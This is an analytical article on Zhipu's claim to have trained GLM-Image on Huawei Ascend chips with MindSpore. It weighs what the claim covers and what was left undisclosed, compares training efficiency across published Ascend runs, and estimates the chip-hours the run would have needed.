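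CANN's operator combines this calculation with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. According to the MindSpore project, the fused operator makes the loss oscillate less and training converge more stably. The formulas suggest a narrower effect, because the average is never used to update the parameters, which therefore oscillate as before. The improvement appears when developers test or release the averaged copy. It comes from the averaging, which works the same way on any chip, not from fusing the two calculations.

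Fusing the AdamW update with parameter averaging saves only a little memory traffic. With four bytes per number, an AdamW kernel reads and writes 28 bytes for each parameter, and a separate averaging kernel adds 12. The fused operator moves 36 bytes instead of 40 because it doesn't have to read the new parameter again. For a model of 7 billion parameters, the size of GLM-Image's decoder, that saves about 0.02 seconds per step on a single 910B, and less if several chips share the work. The averaged copy of the parameters takes up another 28 gigabytes. Fusion would save more if the AdamW calculation had previously consisted of many small operators.

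On Nvidia chips, PyTorch users can combine a fused AdamW with a built-in averaging tool. For PyTorch on Ascend, MindSpeed's feature list (*特性列表*) includes a version that fuses AdamW with averaging among its features for multimodal models. It is slightly puzzling that the GLM-Image post includes this optimizer, because diffusion training concerns the decoder, while the post's sentence about the Atlas server mentions only the autoregressive half.

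### What the gains amount to

If the gains from pipelined dispatch and separate streams are independent, they multiply to give a combined speedup of 1.20 × 1.10 = 1.32, so a run that would have taken 132 days takes 100. COC would raise the speedup to about 1.36 if exposed communication took up 20% of the remaining time, and would raise it less if the share was smaller.

The percentage gain from each optimisation may well depend on which others were already in place, and the MindSpore project doesn't say in what order it measured the gains. Suppose the host needs 1,000 microseconds to issue a group of operators, while the chip needs 750 to compute and 150 to communicate. Separate streams could reduce the chip's time from 900 to 750, but the group would still take 1,000 because of the host. If the developers first reduced the host's time to 600, the same change would make training 20% faster.

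The Pangu Team did publish the order in which it applied its optimisations. Each row of its results includes the optimisations before it, so the ratio between neighbouring rows gives the contribution of each step. Overlapping communication with computation made training 1.11 times as fast, host-side optimisations added a further factor of 1.16, and fused operators added 1.06, for a combined factor of 1.37. These numbers are close to those for GLM-Image, although Pangu Ultra MoE is a far larger model of a different type and its developers used Huawei's PyTorch-based software. The similarity makes the GLM-Image percentages believable, though both sets come from Huawei or a project it leads. It also suggests that slow dispatch is a general problem on Ascend servers rather than one specific to MindSpore.

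None of this shows how well the chips performed in absolute terms. A 1.32-fold improvement could have raised the useful share of the chips' peak speed from 25% to 33%, which would be respectable, or from 10% to 13%, which would be poor.

The later announcement of MindSpore 2.10 reports an average ratio of 1.20 between Atlas A2 products and the Nvidia A100 on 34 test networks. The ratio compares how much each chip gained from compilation, not how fast it was, and a larger gain can simply mean that there was more inefficiency to remove. Suppose compilation shortens a task from 100 to 80 milliseconds on the A100 and from 300 to 200 on the Atlas. The ratio is then 1.5 ÷ 1.25 = 1.2 in the Atlas's favor, but the Atlas still takes two and a half times as long.

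MindSpore extended dynamic mode further in later releases, without giving more detail about the GLM-Image run. Version 2.8, released on 29 January 2026 (MindSpore, 2026), gave programmers more control over the intermediate results that the framework stores for backpropagation. With version 2.10, they can choose for each operator whether to keep its result, recalculate it later or move it to the host's memory until the chip needs it. These options address the high memory use that the GLM-Image post names as a challenge. The only specific remedy in the post was the shared memory pool.

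The post also reports only successes. It does not mention failed chips, interrupted runs, faulty kernels or checks of numerical accuracy. Training on hundreds of accelerators normally involves some of these problems, whoever made the chips, and the time lost to them can matter as much as a gain of 10 or 20%.

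## How much of the training the claim covers

Zhipu and the MindSpore project describe how much of the training ran on Huawei hardware in two ways that don't quite agree. In the headline of its post, MindSpore calls GLM-Image the first state-of-the-art multimodal model trained on an "independently innovated" computing base, a stock Chinese phrase for home-grown technology, and in the introduction it extends this claim to the whole course of the training. In a more detailed sentence, it says only that the model's "autoregressive structure" went through the full process, from data preprocessing to large-scale training, on the Atlas 800T A2 and MindSpore. Zhipu used the same line in its own Chinese statement, but its English technical post explained the architecture and the training stages at length without mentioning Huawei.

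Most English-language reports omit the qualifier. The press report excerpted in Briefly's *Chinese AI firm trains state-of-the-art model entirely on Huawei chips* repeats the phrase about preprocessing and large-scale training almost word for word, but applies it to the whole model and adds "without relying on Western hardware". MindSpore's post describes what Zhipu did on Huawei's equipment, but does not rule out that Zhipu used other chips for part of the work. Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *How GLM-Image Generates High‑Quality Text‑to‑Image on Huawei Ascend Chips*, goes further and lists preprocessing, pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as one pipeline for a model "fully trained" on the Atlas servers.

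### One module or both

The best argument for taking the detailed sentence literally is that naming only half of the model would weaken Zhipu's claim for no reason if it had trained the entire model on Ascend chips. The design also allows the two halves to be trained separately, so Zhipu could have trained the diffusion decoder on Nvidia GPUs it already had.

The wording may not be that deliberate, though. MindSpore calls the diffusion half a "decoder" in the introduction and an "encoder" a few lines later, so nobody edited the post very closely. It also describes GLM-Image as a "discrete autoregressive image generation model", and someone who thinks of it that way could write "the model's autoregressive structure" to mean the whole model.

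The fused operator for AdamW and parameter averaging is the best evidence that the decoder was trained on Ascend chips. MindSpore presents it in a section on GLM-Image's training, as a remedy for a loss that oscillates late in diffusion training. The autoregressive module does no diffusion training, so the operator would not belong in that section if the decoder had never trained on Ascend chips. But the sentence about the operator describes what CANN's operator library provides, and a vendor may well advertise a product that this customer didn't use. The operator is also the only one of the four remedies without a measured gain.

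MindSpore's statement that its software sped up pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning doesn't show that the decoder was trained with it, because the autoregressive module alone could have gone through all three stages. That module's reinforcement learning also required running the decoder, perhaps on the same servers, but running the decoder is inference, not training.

Zhipu may also have trained the decoder mostly on other chips and used Ascend only for the last stage, when averaging helps most. Everything in MindSpore's post about the operator and the autoregressive module would then be accurate, and only the statements about the whole training process would be exaggerated.

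The two wordings are easiest to reconcile if "whole" refers to the stages of training and "autoregressive structure" to the part of the model that went through them. On that reading, Zhipu trained 9 billion of the model's 16 billion parameters on Huawei hardware. Both companies' statements agree about those 9 billion. The operator makes it fairly likely that at least some of the decoder's training also ran on Ascend chips, but it isn't evidence that all of it did.

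### Where the training began

"Whole training" is also ambiguous about the starting point. The autoregressive module began with the parameters of GLM-4-9B-0414, so it had substantial language ability before any training on image tokens. Neither the model card nor MindSpore's post names the chips that Zhipu used to train that earlier model.

Zhipu most likely trained GLM-4-9B-0414 on Nvidia chips. Tsinghua University and Zhipu had trained GLM-130B, their 2022 large language model, on 768 Nvidia A100s. The US government put Zhipu on the Entity List only three months before the release of GLM-4-9B-0414, so the company could still have used GPUs it already had or rented. This is an inference from Zhipu's history, and the company may have used Ascend chips for some of the work.

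The earlier training of GLM-4-9B-0414 could easily have been the larger part. If the model learned from 10 trillion tokens, a normal amount for a language model of its size in 2025, Zhipu would have had to train on about 10 billion pictures of 1,024 tokens each to process the same number of tokens.

For testing whether the hardware and software work, continued training is nearly as good as training from random numbers, because every step uses the same forward calculation, backpropagation and optimiser. It is a weaker test of endurance, because a shorter run has fewer chances to fail and a model that starts from good parameters skips the early phase, when training is often least stable. Whether Zhipu could have built GLM-Image without ever having had access to Nvidia chips depends on the hardware used to train the model it started from, which nobody has disclosed.

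GLM-Image also includes parts derived from Google models, which Google trains on its own chips. The tokenizer's image encoder descends from SigLIP 2, and the glyph encoder, Glyph-ByT5, builds on ByT5. "No US chips" therefore can't be true of every learned parameter in GLM-Image. Hardly any developer uses "trained" that strictly, and few open models would meet that standard. But the reuse of these parts does contradict some reports that Zhipu trained the model "from scratch".

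### What Zhipu did not disclose

One equation links most of the missing facts. The operations that training needs, on the left, equal those that the chips carry out:

6 × parameters × tokens = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

The number of parameters is public, and the peak speed is known to within about 20%. Zhipu has published none of the other four quantities. With the number of tokens and the total chip-hours, an outsider could calculate the utilisation, which is the best single measure of how well Huawei's hardware and software performed.

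| Not disclosed | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Number and variant of the chips | Whether Zhipu used a few servers or a large cluster |
| Length of the run | Whether the chips were fast enough for normal development |
| Amount and sources of the training data | How much computation the model required |
| Utilisation | How much of the chips' speed the software could use |
| Cost | Whether Ascend was a sensible choice commercially |
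| Failed chips, restarts and numerical errors | How reliable the system was over weeks |
| A matching run on Nvidia chips | How the two compare in speed and in the quality of the result |
| Hardware used for the decoder | Whether the claim covers the whole model |

DeepLearning.AI's *Refining Words in Pictures* also says that it is difficult to compare Huawei's efficiency with Nvidia's without knowing the number of chips and the amount of processing used.

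Zhipu's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published on 31 March 2026 under the company's formal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, does not mention GLM-Image, although it discusses several other products launched after the end of that year. It mentions domestic chips only when discussing adapting and running models. The omission isn't evidence against the January statement, since an image generator is a small part of Zhipu's business, but it means that investors got no further detail in the first annual results after the listing.

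According to its accounts, Zhipu spent RMB3.18 billion on research and development in 2025, 45% more than the year before. It attributes part of the increase to fees for outside suppliers of computing power. Its capital expenditure fell by 84%, to RMB74.7 million, because it now mostly buys computing as a service. The Atlas servers that trained GLM-Image may therefore have belonged to another company, in which case Zhipu may not know some of the missing details, such as which factory made the chips.

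Chinese developers can be more open than this. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that China Telecom livestreamed the control system of a training run for three days in late November 2026, showing the status of more than 8,000 Ascend cards. A livestream can be staged, but it commits a company to far more than a sentence in a press release does. Meituan, a delivery company, said it used 50,000 cards for its own model.

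### What outsiders can check

The released weights are good evidence of what Zhipu built but very poor evidence of which chips it used to train the model, because any chip with enough memory can run them. For example, one developer has converted them for Apple computers, where the autoregressive module produces about 36 tokens per second on an M4 Max chip, according to the conversion's page, *GLM-Image*.

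In principle, the hardware affects the trained model, because chips round numbers and the result depends on the order in which they add them. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, numbers between 256 and 512 have to be even. A chip that adds 1 to 256 rounds 257 back to 256, and adding another 1 changes nothing. If it adds the two ones first, it gets 258. Real chips usually keep running totals in a more precise format, so the differences are much smaller, but they grow over many thousands of training steps, and two kinds of chip end up with different parameters.

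An outsider with only the finished weights cannot check which hardware trained GLM-Image. Two runs on identical chips end up with different parameters if the examples come in a different order, and there is no reference run for comparison. For outsiders to check the hardware, Zhipu would have to release its data, the order of the examples, and copies of the model saved during training. Someone with Atlas servers could then repeat a short stretch of training between two saved copies and see whether the resulting parameters match. This check would still be imperfect because large runs are not always exactly repeatable, even on the same machines.

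The weights are more useful for checking whether GLM-Image started from GLM-4-9B-0414. Zhipu said it froze the text embeddings while training the autoregressive module. Both models are open, so anyone can download them and compare their embedding tables. If Zhipu kept the embeddings frozen throughout training, the tables should be identical, which would not happen if GLM-Image had been trained from scratch.

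The published code does not support the hardware claim either. According to a copy of the model card, *GLM-Image*, the full implementation is in the Transformers and Diffusers libraries. The released model runs on PyTorch through both. If Zhipu trained the autoregressive module in MindSpore, it must have converted the parameters to a format these libraries can read.

Huawei's inference guide for Ascend servers, *GLM-Image*, uses PyTorch rather than MindSpore. Users install PyTorch and torch_npu, then load the model through Diffusers. MindSpore's post announcing the model links to the original of this guide. Most people who want to run an image generator already use PyTorch, so the choice isn't suspicious. But it means that the one published way of running GLM-Image on Ascend that Huawei's partners promoted on the day doesn't test MindSpore, the software named in the claim.

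It is less clear whether Zhipu or Huawei published any MindSpore code for training GLM-Image. Baobao Algorithm Notes describes the training scripts as public. MindSpore had good reason to link to such scripts, but its post links only to the inference guide, a ready-made software package for inference, and the MindSpore project's general pages. If the scripts exist, other laboratories could use them to see how Zhipu divided the model among the chips, which operators it used, and perhaps whether the decoder was included. The scripts would still only describe a training run, not document one that took place.

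### The 64 cards and the 910C

Two hardware details circulating online would fill part of the gap if they were reliable. One is that Zhipu used 64 accelerators, or eight Atlas servers. An article also titled *GLM-Image* on Juejin, a Chinese site for programmers, gives this number without a source. No statement from Zhipu, Huawei or the MindSpore project contains it.

The rest of the Juejin article seems unreliable. It lists the framework as MindSpore 2.0, a 2023 version, but the pipelined dispatch used for GLM-Image belongs to much later releases. It also describes a text encoder in the style of BERT, an older Google language model, and an image encoder with 9.8 million parameters, neither of which is in Zhipu's account of the architecture. The number 64 may come from a misreading of Huawei's inference guide, which has a heading for a single-card test on an "Atlas-800I-A2-64g", where 64 is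 the card's memory in gigabytes.

Mammoth Times' *The Silicon Great Wall Cracks* (2026), a promotional article by TokenRing AI, a company that sells AI tools, says the chips were Ascend 910Cs. The article also names the Atlas 800T A2, but that server holds the older 910B, so the two statements can't both be right. MindSpore's post names the server but not the chip, so someone relying on it could get the chip wrong.

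TokenRing's article has other errors. It dates Zhipu's addition to the Entity List to early 2024, a year too early, and calls Zhipu's share sale a $7.5 billion offering before saying it raised $558 million. The phrase "from scratch" also appears in this article. No primary source supports either the 64 cards or the 910C, so neither belongs in an estimate of the run. Combining them would give an unsupported figure equivalent to about 128 910Bs.

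### First at what

Reports worded the claim to be "first" differently, dropping or moving its qualifiers. Ding's Bloomberg report, *Z.ai releases GLM-Image*, attributes the claim to the company. So does The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-Image uses semantic tokens*, which adds that Zhipu "likely" used the Atlas 800T A2. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei’s AI Chip* gives two versions in consecutive sentences, and the table gives the broader one.

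| Source | GLM-Image is the first ... |
|---|---|
| MindSpore, headline | state-of-the-art multimodal model trained on a home-grown computing base |
| TMTPost | state-of-the-art multimodal model fully trained on domestic chips |
| *Refining Words in Pictures* | open-source multimodal model trained entirely on Chinese hardware |
| The Decoder | open image model trained entirely on Chinese hardware |
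| eWeek | fully domestically trained AI model in China |

eWeek's version of the claim is wrong by several years. In 2021 Huawei used MindSpore to train PanGu-α, a language model with up to 200 billion parameters, on 2,048 of its original Ascend 910 chips. Pangu Pro MoE and Pangu Ultra MoE followed in 2025, trained on later Ascend chips. All three are far larger than GLM-Image.

These were language models, so they don't contradict a claim about multimodal ones. Huawei also trained MindVL on Ascend chips. That model handles both pictures and text, and it appeared in 2025, months before GLM-Image. It answers questions about pictures and does not create them, but "multimodal" normally covers both kinds of model. Zhipu's claim to be first therefore depends on the words "state of the art".

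That phrase refers only to text rendering among open models. A "first" that depends on leading one kind of test is easy to defend but is weak evidence about the hardware, because the lead came from the model's design, data and rewards. The Decoder's wording avoids this problem by limiting the claim to open image models and leaving out their quality. But that claim would also be weakened most if Zhipu trained the model's decoder on other chips, because the decoder is the half that produces the image.

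## Measured training runs on similar chips, and an estimate for GLM-Image

Other developers have published figures from training on the same generation of Ascend chips that Zhipu used. These figures show what fraction of a 910B's peak speed training can reach in practice, which is the main thing an outsider needs to know to estimate the size of Zhipu's run.

### Model FLOPs utilisation

Developers usually express training speed as model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into arithmetic the model needs. FLOPs are floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that make up nearly all of the work. With the shortcut of six operations per parameter for each token,

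MFU = (6 × parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip)

A 910B2 has a peak of 376 trillion operations per second. If it trains a 9-billion-parameter model at 2,000 tokens per second, it does 6 × 9 billion × 2,000 = 108 trillion necessary operations per second, so its MFU is 29%.

MFU excludes repeated work. To save memory, developers often discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculate them during backpropagation. If they recalculate everything, the chip does about eight operations per parameter instead of six, but only six count toward MFU. A chip whose arithmetic units run at 40% of their peak would then have an MFU of 30%.

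No large training run comes near 100% of its chips' peak speed. Meta reported 38 to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model, which it trained on up to 16,000 H100s. Because peak speeds differ between chips, 40% is about 396 trillion operations per second on an H100 and 150 trillion on a 910B2.

### Huawei's large language models

*Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports an MFU of just over 52%, the highest Huawei has published for a large Ascend cluster. Huawei's Pangu Team trained a dense language model with 135 billion parameters on 13.2 trillion tokens, using 8,192 Ascend chips in servers whose memory and links match those of the Atlas 800T A2.

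The model was far too large for one server, so the team split each matrix multiplication across the eight chips in a server and divided the network's layers among a pipeline of eight servers. The cluster held 128 of these 64-chip groups, which worked on different data. For most of the training, each step used 2,048 sequences, or 16 per group. With 16 micro-batches and eight pipeline stages, the chips are idle for 7 ÷ 23, or about 30%, of the time.

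The team reduced this idle time to 6.8% by giving each chip six small groups of layers from different depths of the network instead of one large group. A micro-batch then reaches the last chip in about a sixth of the time, so the chips at the end of the pipeline start work sooner. After the team made the load more even across stages, MFU was about 43%. Fused operators and better handling of long sequences raised it to 52%. This is a gain of nine percentage points, or 21% in relative terms, although the paper calls it a 9% relative improvement.

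The whole pre-training took about 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations by the six-operations rule. Running at 52% of a 910B2's peak, 8,192 chips would need 77 days for that, without interruptions. This run is the strongest published evidence that Ascend chips of this generation can sustain a very large run, but the evidence comes from Huawei, which sells the chips.

Zhipu may not have reached the same 52%. Pangu Ultra's main matrices are 12,288 numbers wide, compared with 4,096 in the language model that GLM-Image started from. *Pangu Ultra MoE*, from the same team, notes that Ascend chips have a lot of computing power relative to their memory and link bandwidth, so wider models use them better. But GLM-Image's autoregressive module is small enough to train without a pipeline, so Zhipu could have avoided the idle time that pipelines cause. Most of Pangu Ultra's training used sequences of about 4,000 tokens,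 close to GLM-Image's longest.

For Pangu Ultra MoE, Huawei reports a much lower MFU of 30.0% on about 6,000 chips. The model has 718 billion parameters but uses only 39 billion for each token. In most layers, a small network called a router picks eight of 256 sub-networks, called experts, to process the token. The experts are on different chips, so tokens have to be sent between chips and back, and the chips whose experts are picked most often have more work. Moving experts between chips during training to even out the load improved MFU by a tenth.

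The team had started at 18.9% on about 4,000 chips. Besides making communication and host improvements similar to Zhipu's, it achieved a large gain by changing how training used memory. It recalculated only the intermediate results that took little compute to reproduce and moved some others to the host's memory, which made training 15.8% faster than recalculating whole layers.

Huawei also designed the model around the chip. It simulated about 10,000 combinations of width, depth and number of experts and chose the one with the highest predicted speed. It recommends matrix dimensions that are multiples of 256, because they still divide evenly into the cube unit's 16×16 blocks after a split across several chips. Zhipu had much less freedom to choose dimensions, since the autoregressive module took its dimensions from GLM-4-9B-0414.

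The 30% figure is hard to reproduce from the other numbers in the paper. The cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second, or about 243 per chip. At six operations per parameter for each token, and 39 billion parameters, that is 57 trillion operations per second per chip, or 15% of a 910B2's peak. The true figure is higher because this estimate leaves out the attention step's comparisons between tokens, and perhaps an extra layer that predicts a second token ahead. But these additions don't obviously double it, and the paper does not give the peak speed it used. The relative improvement is better supported, because tokens per second per chip and the reported MFU both rose about 1.6-fold between the two set-ups.

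Huawei trained both models with its PyTorch-based software, not MindSpore, so the results are better evidence about the chips and CANN than about the framework Zhipu used.

### Models closer to GLM-Image in size

MindVL is the published case closest to GLM-Image in subject matter. Chen and colleagues at Huawei trained an 8-billion-parameter version. MindVL doesn't create pictures, but its training resembles that of GLM-Image's autoregressive module because both start from an existing language model and learn to predict the next token in sequences that mix text with pictures.

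The training used 447 billion tokens in three stages:

| Stage | Tokens | Parameters that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 billion | Only a small adapter between the image encoder and the language model |
| Multitask training | 179 billion | All |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12 billion | All |

The warm-up took less arithmetic per token than full training because the language model was frozen. The chips still had to pass gradients back through it to adjust the adapter, but they could skip calculating gradients for its parameters, so each token took about four operations per parameter instead of six. The three stages together come to about 1.7 × 10²² operations for the language model, about a third of what a 9-billion-parameter module would need for a trillion tokens.

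MindVL-8B averaged 86.5 on six tests of reading and understanding pictures, compared with 86.4 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Chen and colleagues point out that Alibaba used more than 4.1 trillion tokens, about ten times as many. This comparison understates the training behind MindVL, which benefited from much of Alibaba's training because its image encoder came from a larger model in the same Alibaba family and its language model, Qwen3, was also Alibaba's.

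The researchers also improved the score by averaging the parameters of three versions trained with different sequence lengths to get the final model. The three versions scored 85.3, 85.8 and 85.3 individually. Searching for the image resolution that worked best at test time helped too. MindVL is still good evidence that training a multimodal model on Ascend can give competitive results, but weak evidence that the chips make training more efficient. The main text of the paper gives neither a chip count nor an MFU.

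The researchers checked that the arithmetic was right by feeding hundreds of identical inputs through their own software and a standard implementation. The average absolute and relative differences stayed within 0.005. Their training loss curves were also very similar to those of several other tools, including some from the Nvidia ecosystem. This kind of check matters as much as speed for a laboratory moving to new chips. No comparable check is public for GLM-Image.

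BitCPM-CANN is useful because its developers don't work for Huawei. ModelBest, a Beijing company with roots at Tsinghua University, releases its models through the open-source community OpenBMB. According to OpenBMB's 2026 model card for *BitCPM-CANN-3B*, the family has four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, all trained on Ascend chips.

These are ternary models, in which every weight in a group is −1, 0 or 1 times a common scale. Each weight therefore takes about 1.58 bits (log₂ 3) instead of the usual 16. During training, the software keeps precise weights and rounds them for the forward pass. Rounding has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the rounded value the same. The software therefore skips the rounding step during backpropagation and applies the resulting gradient to the precise weights.

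The rounding slowed each 910B only slightly, from 155 trillion operations per second in ordinary training to 148 trillion in ternary training. The rate in ordinary training is 41% of a 910B2's peak, or about 50% of the peak of a variant with 20 cores.

The model card also reports a lower result from two servers with 16 cards in total, where the 8-billion-parameter model trained at about 1,340 tokens per second per card. By the usual formula, that is 64 trillion operations per second, or 17% of a 910B2's peak. The model card says this test used 910Cs. If each card was a full 910C with two dies, utilisation was half that. The two figures may differ because the set-ups did, or the higher one may include recalculated operations. OpenBMB does not explain the difference, so the most relevant measurement for a model of GLM-Image's size is a range from 17 to 41%.

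The 8-billion-parameter ternary model averaged 77.8 on eleven tests, or 95.7% of the 81.3 scored by its full-precision counterpart from the MiniCPM4 family. The smallest model kept 90.1% of its counterpart's score. *MiniCPM4* (2025) had already introduced a ternary method that adapts a model first trained at higher precision. The Ascend models differ from their counterparts in both number format and training, so the lower scores don't show whether the hardware had any effect. But a serious error in the chip's arithmetic would be unlikely to leave the larger models with over 95% of their counterparts' scores.

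The table summarises the speeds. The two percentages for BitCPM-CANN assume the peak of a 910B2.

| Model | Measured by | Parameters used per token | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | 135 billion | 8,192 | 43%, later 52% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Huawei | 39 billion | about 6,000 | 30% reported, at least 15% from throughput |
| MindVL-8B | Huawei | about 8 billion | not given | not given |
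| BitCPM-CANN-8B | ModelBest | 8 billion | 16 in the throughput test | 17% from throughput, 41% from reported chip speed |

For GLM-Image, 30% seems a reasonable central assumption. A dense module that fits on one server should be easier to run efficiently than Pangu Ultra MoE. But Zhipu trained on images of varying sizes, probably used dynamic mode for at least some of the work, and had less experience with the chips than Huawei did.

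### DeepSeek's reported failure

All of these developers had a reason to publish good results, and a laboratory that gives up on a chip rarely writes a paper about it. The best-known report of a failure concerns DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. The Financial Times article *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips* (Olcott and Wu, 2025) cites three people familiar with the matter. They said that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend chips for its next model, R2, but that persistent technical problems led the company to train on Nvidia chips and use Huawei's for inference.

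Two of the people said that Huawei had sent engineers to DeepSeek's office but that DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run. One person said the problems were the main reason R2 missed its planned May launch. DeepSeek and Huawei did not respond to requests for comment.

Many outlets repeated the article without adding evidence. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025), Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) and The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* all retell the same account from the same unnamed people.

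An earlier report gave a different reason for the delay. In June, TechNode's *DeepSeek AI model faces delays amid US chip export restrictions* (2025) cited The Information, a technology news site, which blamed a shortage of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. It also reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was dissatisfied with the model's performance. Olcott and Wu mention his dissatisfaction too, and one of their sources said that labelling the training data had taken longer than expected. These explanations are compatible, because a shortage of Nvidia chips would have hurt DeepSeek more if training on Ascend had failed.

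The technical cause is unclear. An unsuccessful run could mean that chips kept failing, that the loss diverged, or that training was too slow to be worth continuing. Olcott and Wu list unstable chips, slow links and inferior software, but they attribute this list to industry insiders describing Chinese chips in general, not R2.

The model's size alone probably doesn't explain the failure. Huawei's Pangu Team published results for a 718-billion-parameter model that same spring and claimed performance comparable to R1's. But that team could design its model to suit the chip, and its colleagues could change the underlying software. DeepSeek had built its methods for Nvidia hardware and had trained its previous base model, V3, largely with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the 910B's matrix units do not support.

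The DeepSeek report is therefore a good reason not to assume that outside laboratories training frontier models would match Huawei's results. It is a weaker reason to doubt Zhipu's statement, because Zhipu needed to train a dense module of 9 billion parameters and finished months later, when the software had improved. Ritwik Gupta, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Financial Times that Huawei had "growing pains" in training but that leading models trained on its chips were "a matter of time".

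A year later, at least one team had trained a large DeepSeek model on Ascend. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes continued pre-training of all the parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on texts about planning and optimisation problems. The team used a SuperPOD, Huawei's name for a large group of closely linked chips, and two sets of PyTorch-based software. Continued pre-training is easier than training from scratch, but the model is a mixture of experts, so training it poses many of the problems that a small dense model avoids.

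### An estimate of the run

Rearranging the MFU formula gives the chip-hours for GLM-Image's autoregressive module:

chip-hours = (6 × parameters × tokens) ÷ (peak speed × MFU × 3,600)

Training a 9-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes 5.4 × 10²² operations. At 30% of a 910B2's peak, each chip does 113 trillion useful operations per second, so the run takes about 133,000 chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). That is five and a half days on 1,024 chips (128 Atlas servers), 43 days on 128 chips, or nearly two years on a single server.

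Zhipu did not disclose the number of tokens, the MFU or the number of chips, so the table gives results for a range of assumptions. The image counts assume 1,024 tokens per image and ignore prompt text.

| Tokens | Pictures | Chip-hours at 15% MFU | Chip-hours at 30% | Chip-hours at 45% | Days on 1,024 chips at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 100 million | 27,000 | 13,000 | 9,000 | 0.5 |
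| 500 billion | 490 million | 133,000 | 66,000 | 44,000 | 2.7 |
| 1 trillion | 1 billion | 266,000 | 133,000 | 89,000 | 5.4 |
| 3 trillion | 2.9 billion | 798,000 | 399,000 | 266,000 | 16 |

MindVL gives some idea of which rows are realistic. It was trained on 447 billion tokens, which is close to the second row, and its warm-up data alone contained about 606 million examples. A model that generates images probably needs more data than one that only describes them, so one trillion tokens is a plausible guess for GLM-Image. Three trillion would be a lot for a model of this size that had already been trained on language.

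The number of tokens is by far the largest uncertainty, and the chip variant matters less. Training on a trillion tokens at 30% MFU would take 160,000 chip-hours on a 20-core 910B, which would have a peak of 313 trillion operations per second, and 125,000 on a 910B1, which has a peak of 400 trillion.

The shortcut also leaves out the attention scores, as it did for Pangu Ultra MoE. The language model behind GLM-Image has 40 layers, each 4,096 numbers wide. For the longest sequences (4,352 tokens), the scores add at most 16% to the arithmetic, or about 8% if the kernel skips comparisons with later tokens, which the model isn't allowed to see. For the 256-token pictures of the first stage, they add less than 1%.

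Developers usually measure MFU while everything is working, so the calendar time would be longer. If restarts, saving checkpoints and tests took up a fifth of the time, the trillion-token run on 1,024 chips would last 6.8 days instead of 5.4. Failed experiments and trial runs would add to the total, and for a team new to a chip they could well use more computing than the final run. Huawei's simulator, which models each operator on the 910B, predicted 15.5 seconds for a training step of Pangu Ultra MoE that took 17.2. An outside estimate is bound to be much rougher when the amount of training data is unknown.

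The estimate covers only the pre-training of the autoregressive module. It omits the 7-billion-parameter diffusion decoder, the reinforcement learning of both modules, the earlier training of GLM-4-9B-0414, and the conversion of pictures into tokens.

Even the most demanding case in the table, three trillion tokens at 15% MFU, would take 1,024 chips about 32 days. Huawei had already run a single job on eight times as many chips of the same generation. Training the autoregressive module as Zhipu describes would therefore have required no exceptional hardware or efficiency. That makes Zhipu's statement believable, although the calculation shows only that the run was feasible.

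By this estimate, without the combined 1.32-fold speedup from MindSpore's optimisations, the trillion-token run on 1,024 chips would have taken 7.1 days instead of 5.4, a difference that hardly matters. On 128 chips, the same speedup would have saved two weeks.

### What becomes harder in a larger run

GLM-Image's training was far smaller than the largest training runs. GLM-5, the language model Zhipu released in February 2026, has 40 billion active parameters (those used for each token) and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. That comes to about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, 127 times as many as training GLM-Image's autoregressive module on a trillion tokens would take. If run on 910B2 chips at 30% of their peak, GLM-5's training would take almost 17 million chip-hours, or nearly two years on 1,024 chips.

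A laboratory can't finish in the same time just by using 127 times as many chips. Beyond a certain point, a larger batch does little to improve each update, which limits the number of sequences in each training step and leaves less work per chip as chips are added. If Huawei had doubled Pangu Ultra's cluster to 16,384 chips with the same batch, each pipeline would have received eight micro-batches instead of 16. Idle time would have risen from 6.8% to about 13% with the thin slices, and from 30% to 47% without them.

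Developers use the more complicated designs because very large models need so much memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state of a 718-billion-parameter model takes up 11.5 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 180 chips even without intermediate results. Developers therefore have to spread each copy of the model over many servers, and the parts have to exchange data in every layer.

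GLM-Image's autoregressive module needs much less traffic between servers than a mixture of experts does. The chips in each server can first combine their gradients over HCCS. Each chip then handles an eighth of the total, or 2.25 gigabytes, and exchanging that with the other servers takes about 0.18 seconds at 25 gigabytes per second. If each chip processes 8,192 tokens per step at 30% MFU, the arithmetic takes 3.9 seconds, and much of the exchange can happen during that time. In a mixture of experts, a token may have to go to another server and back in many layers, and the next calculation often has to wait for it.

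The number of failures grows with the total chip-hours. If each chip failed once in 50,000 hours (an invented figure), a run of 133,000 chip-hours would have two or three failures, however many chips it used, while one the size of GLM-5 would have more than 300. Each failure can stop the whole cluster. With 1,024 chips, a failure would occur about every 49 hours, so losing an hour each time would waste 2% of the run. With 8,192 chips, a failure would occur every six hours and the loss would be 14%. Zhipu could have restarted a small run by hand a few times, but a large run needs software that automatically detects a faulty chip, replaces it and resumes from a saved copy.

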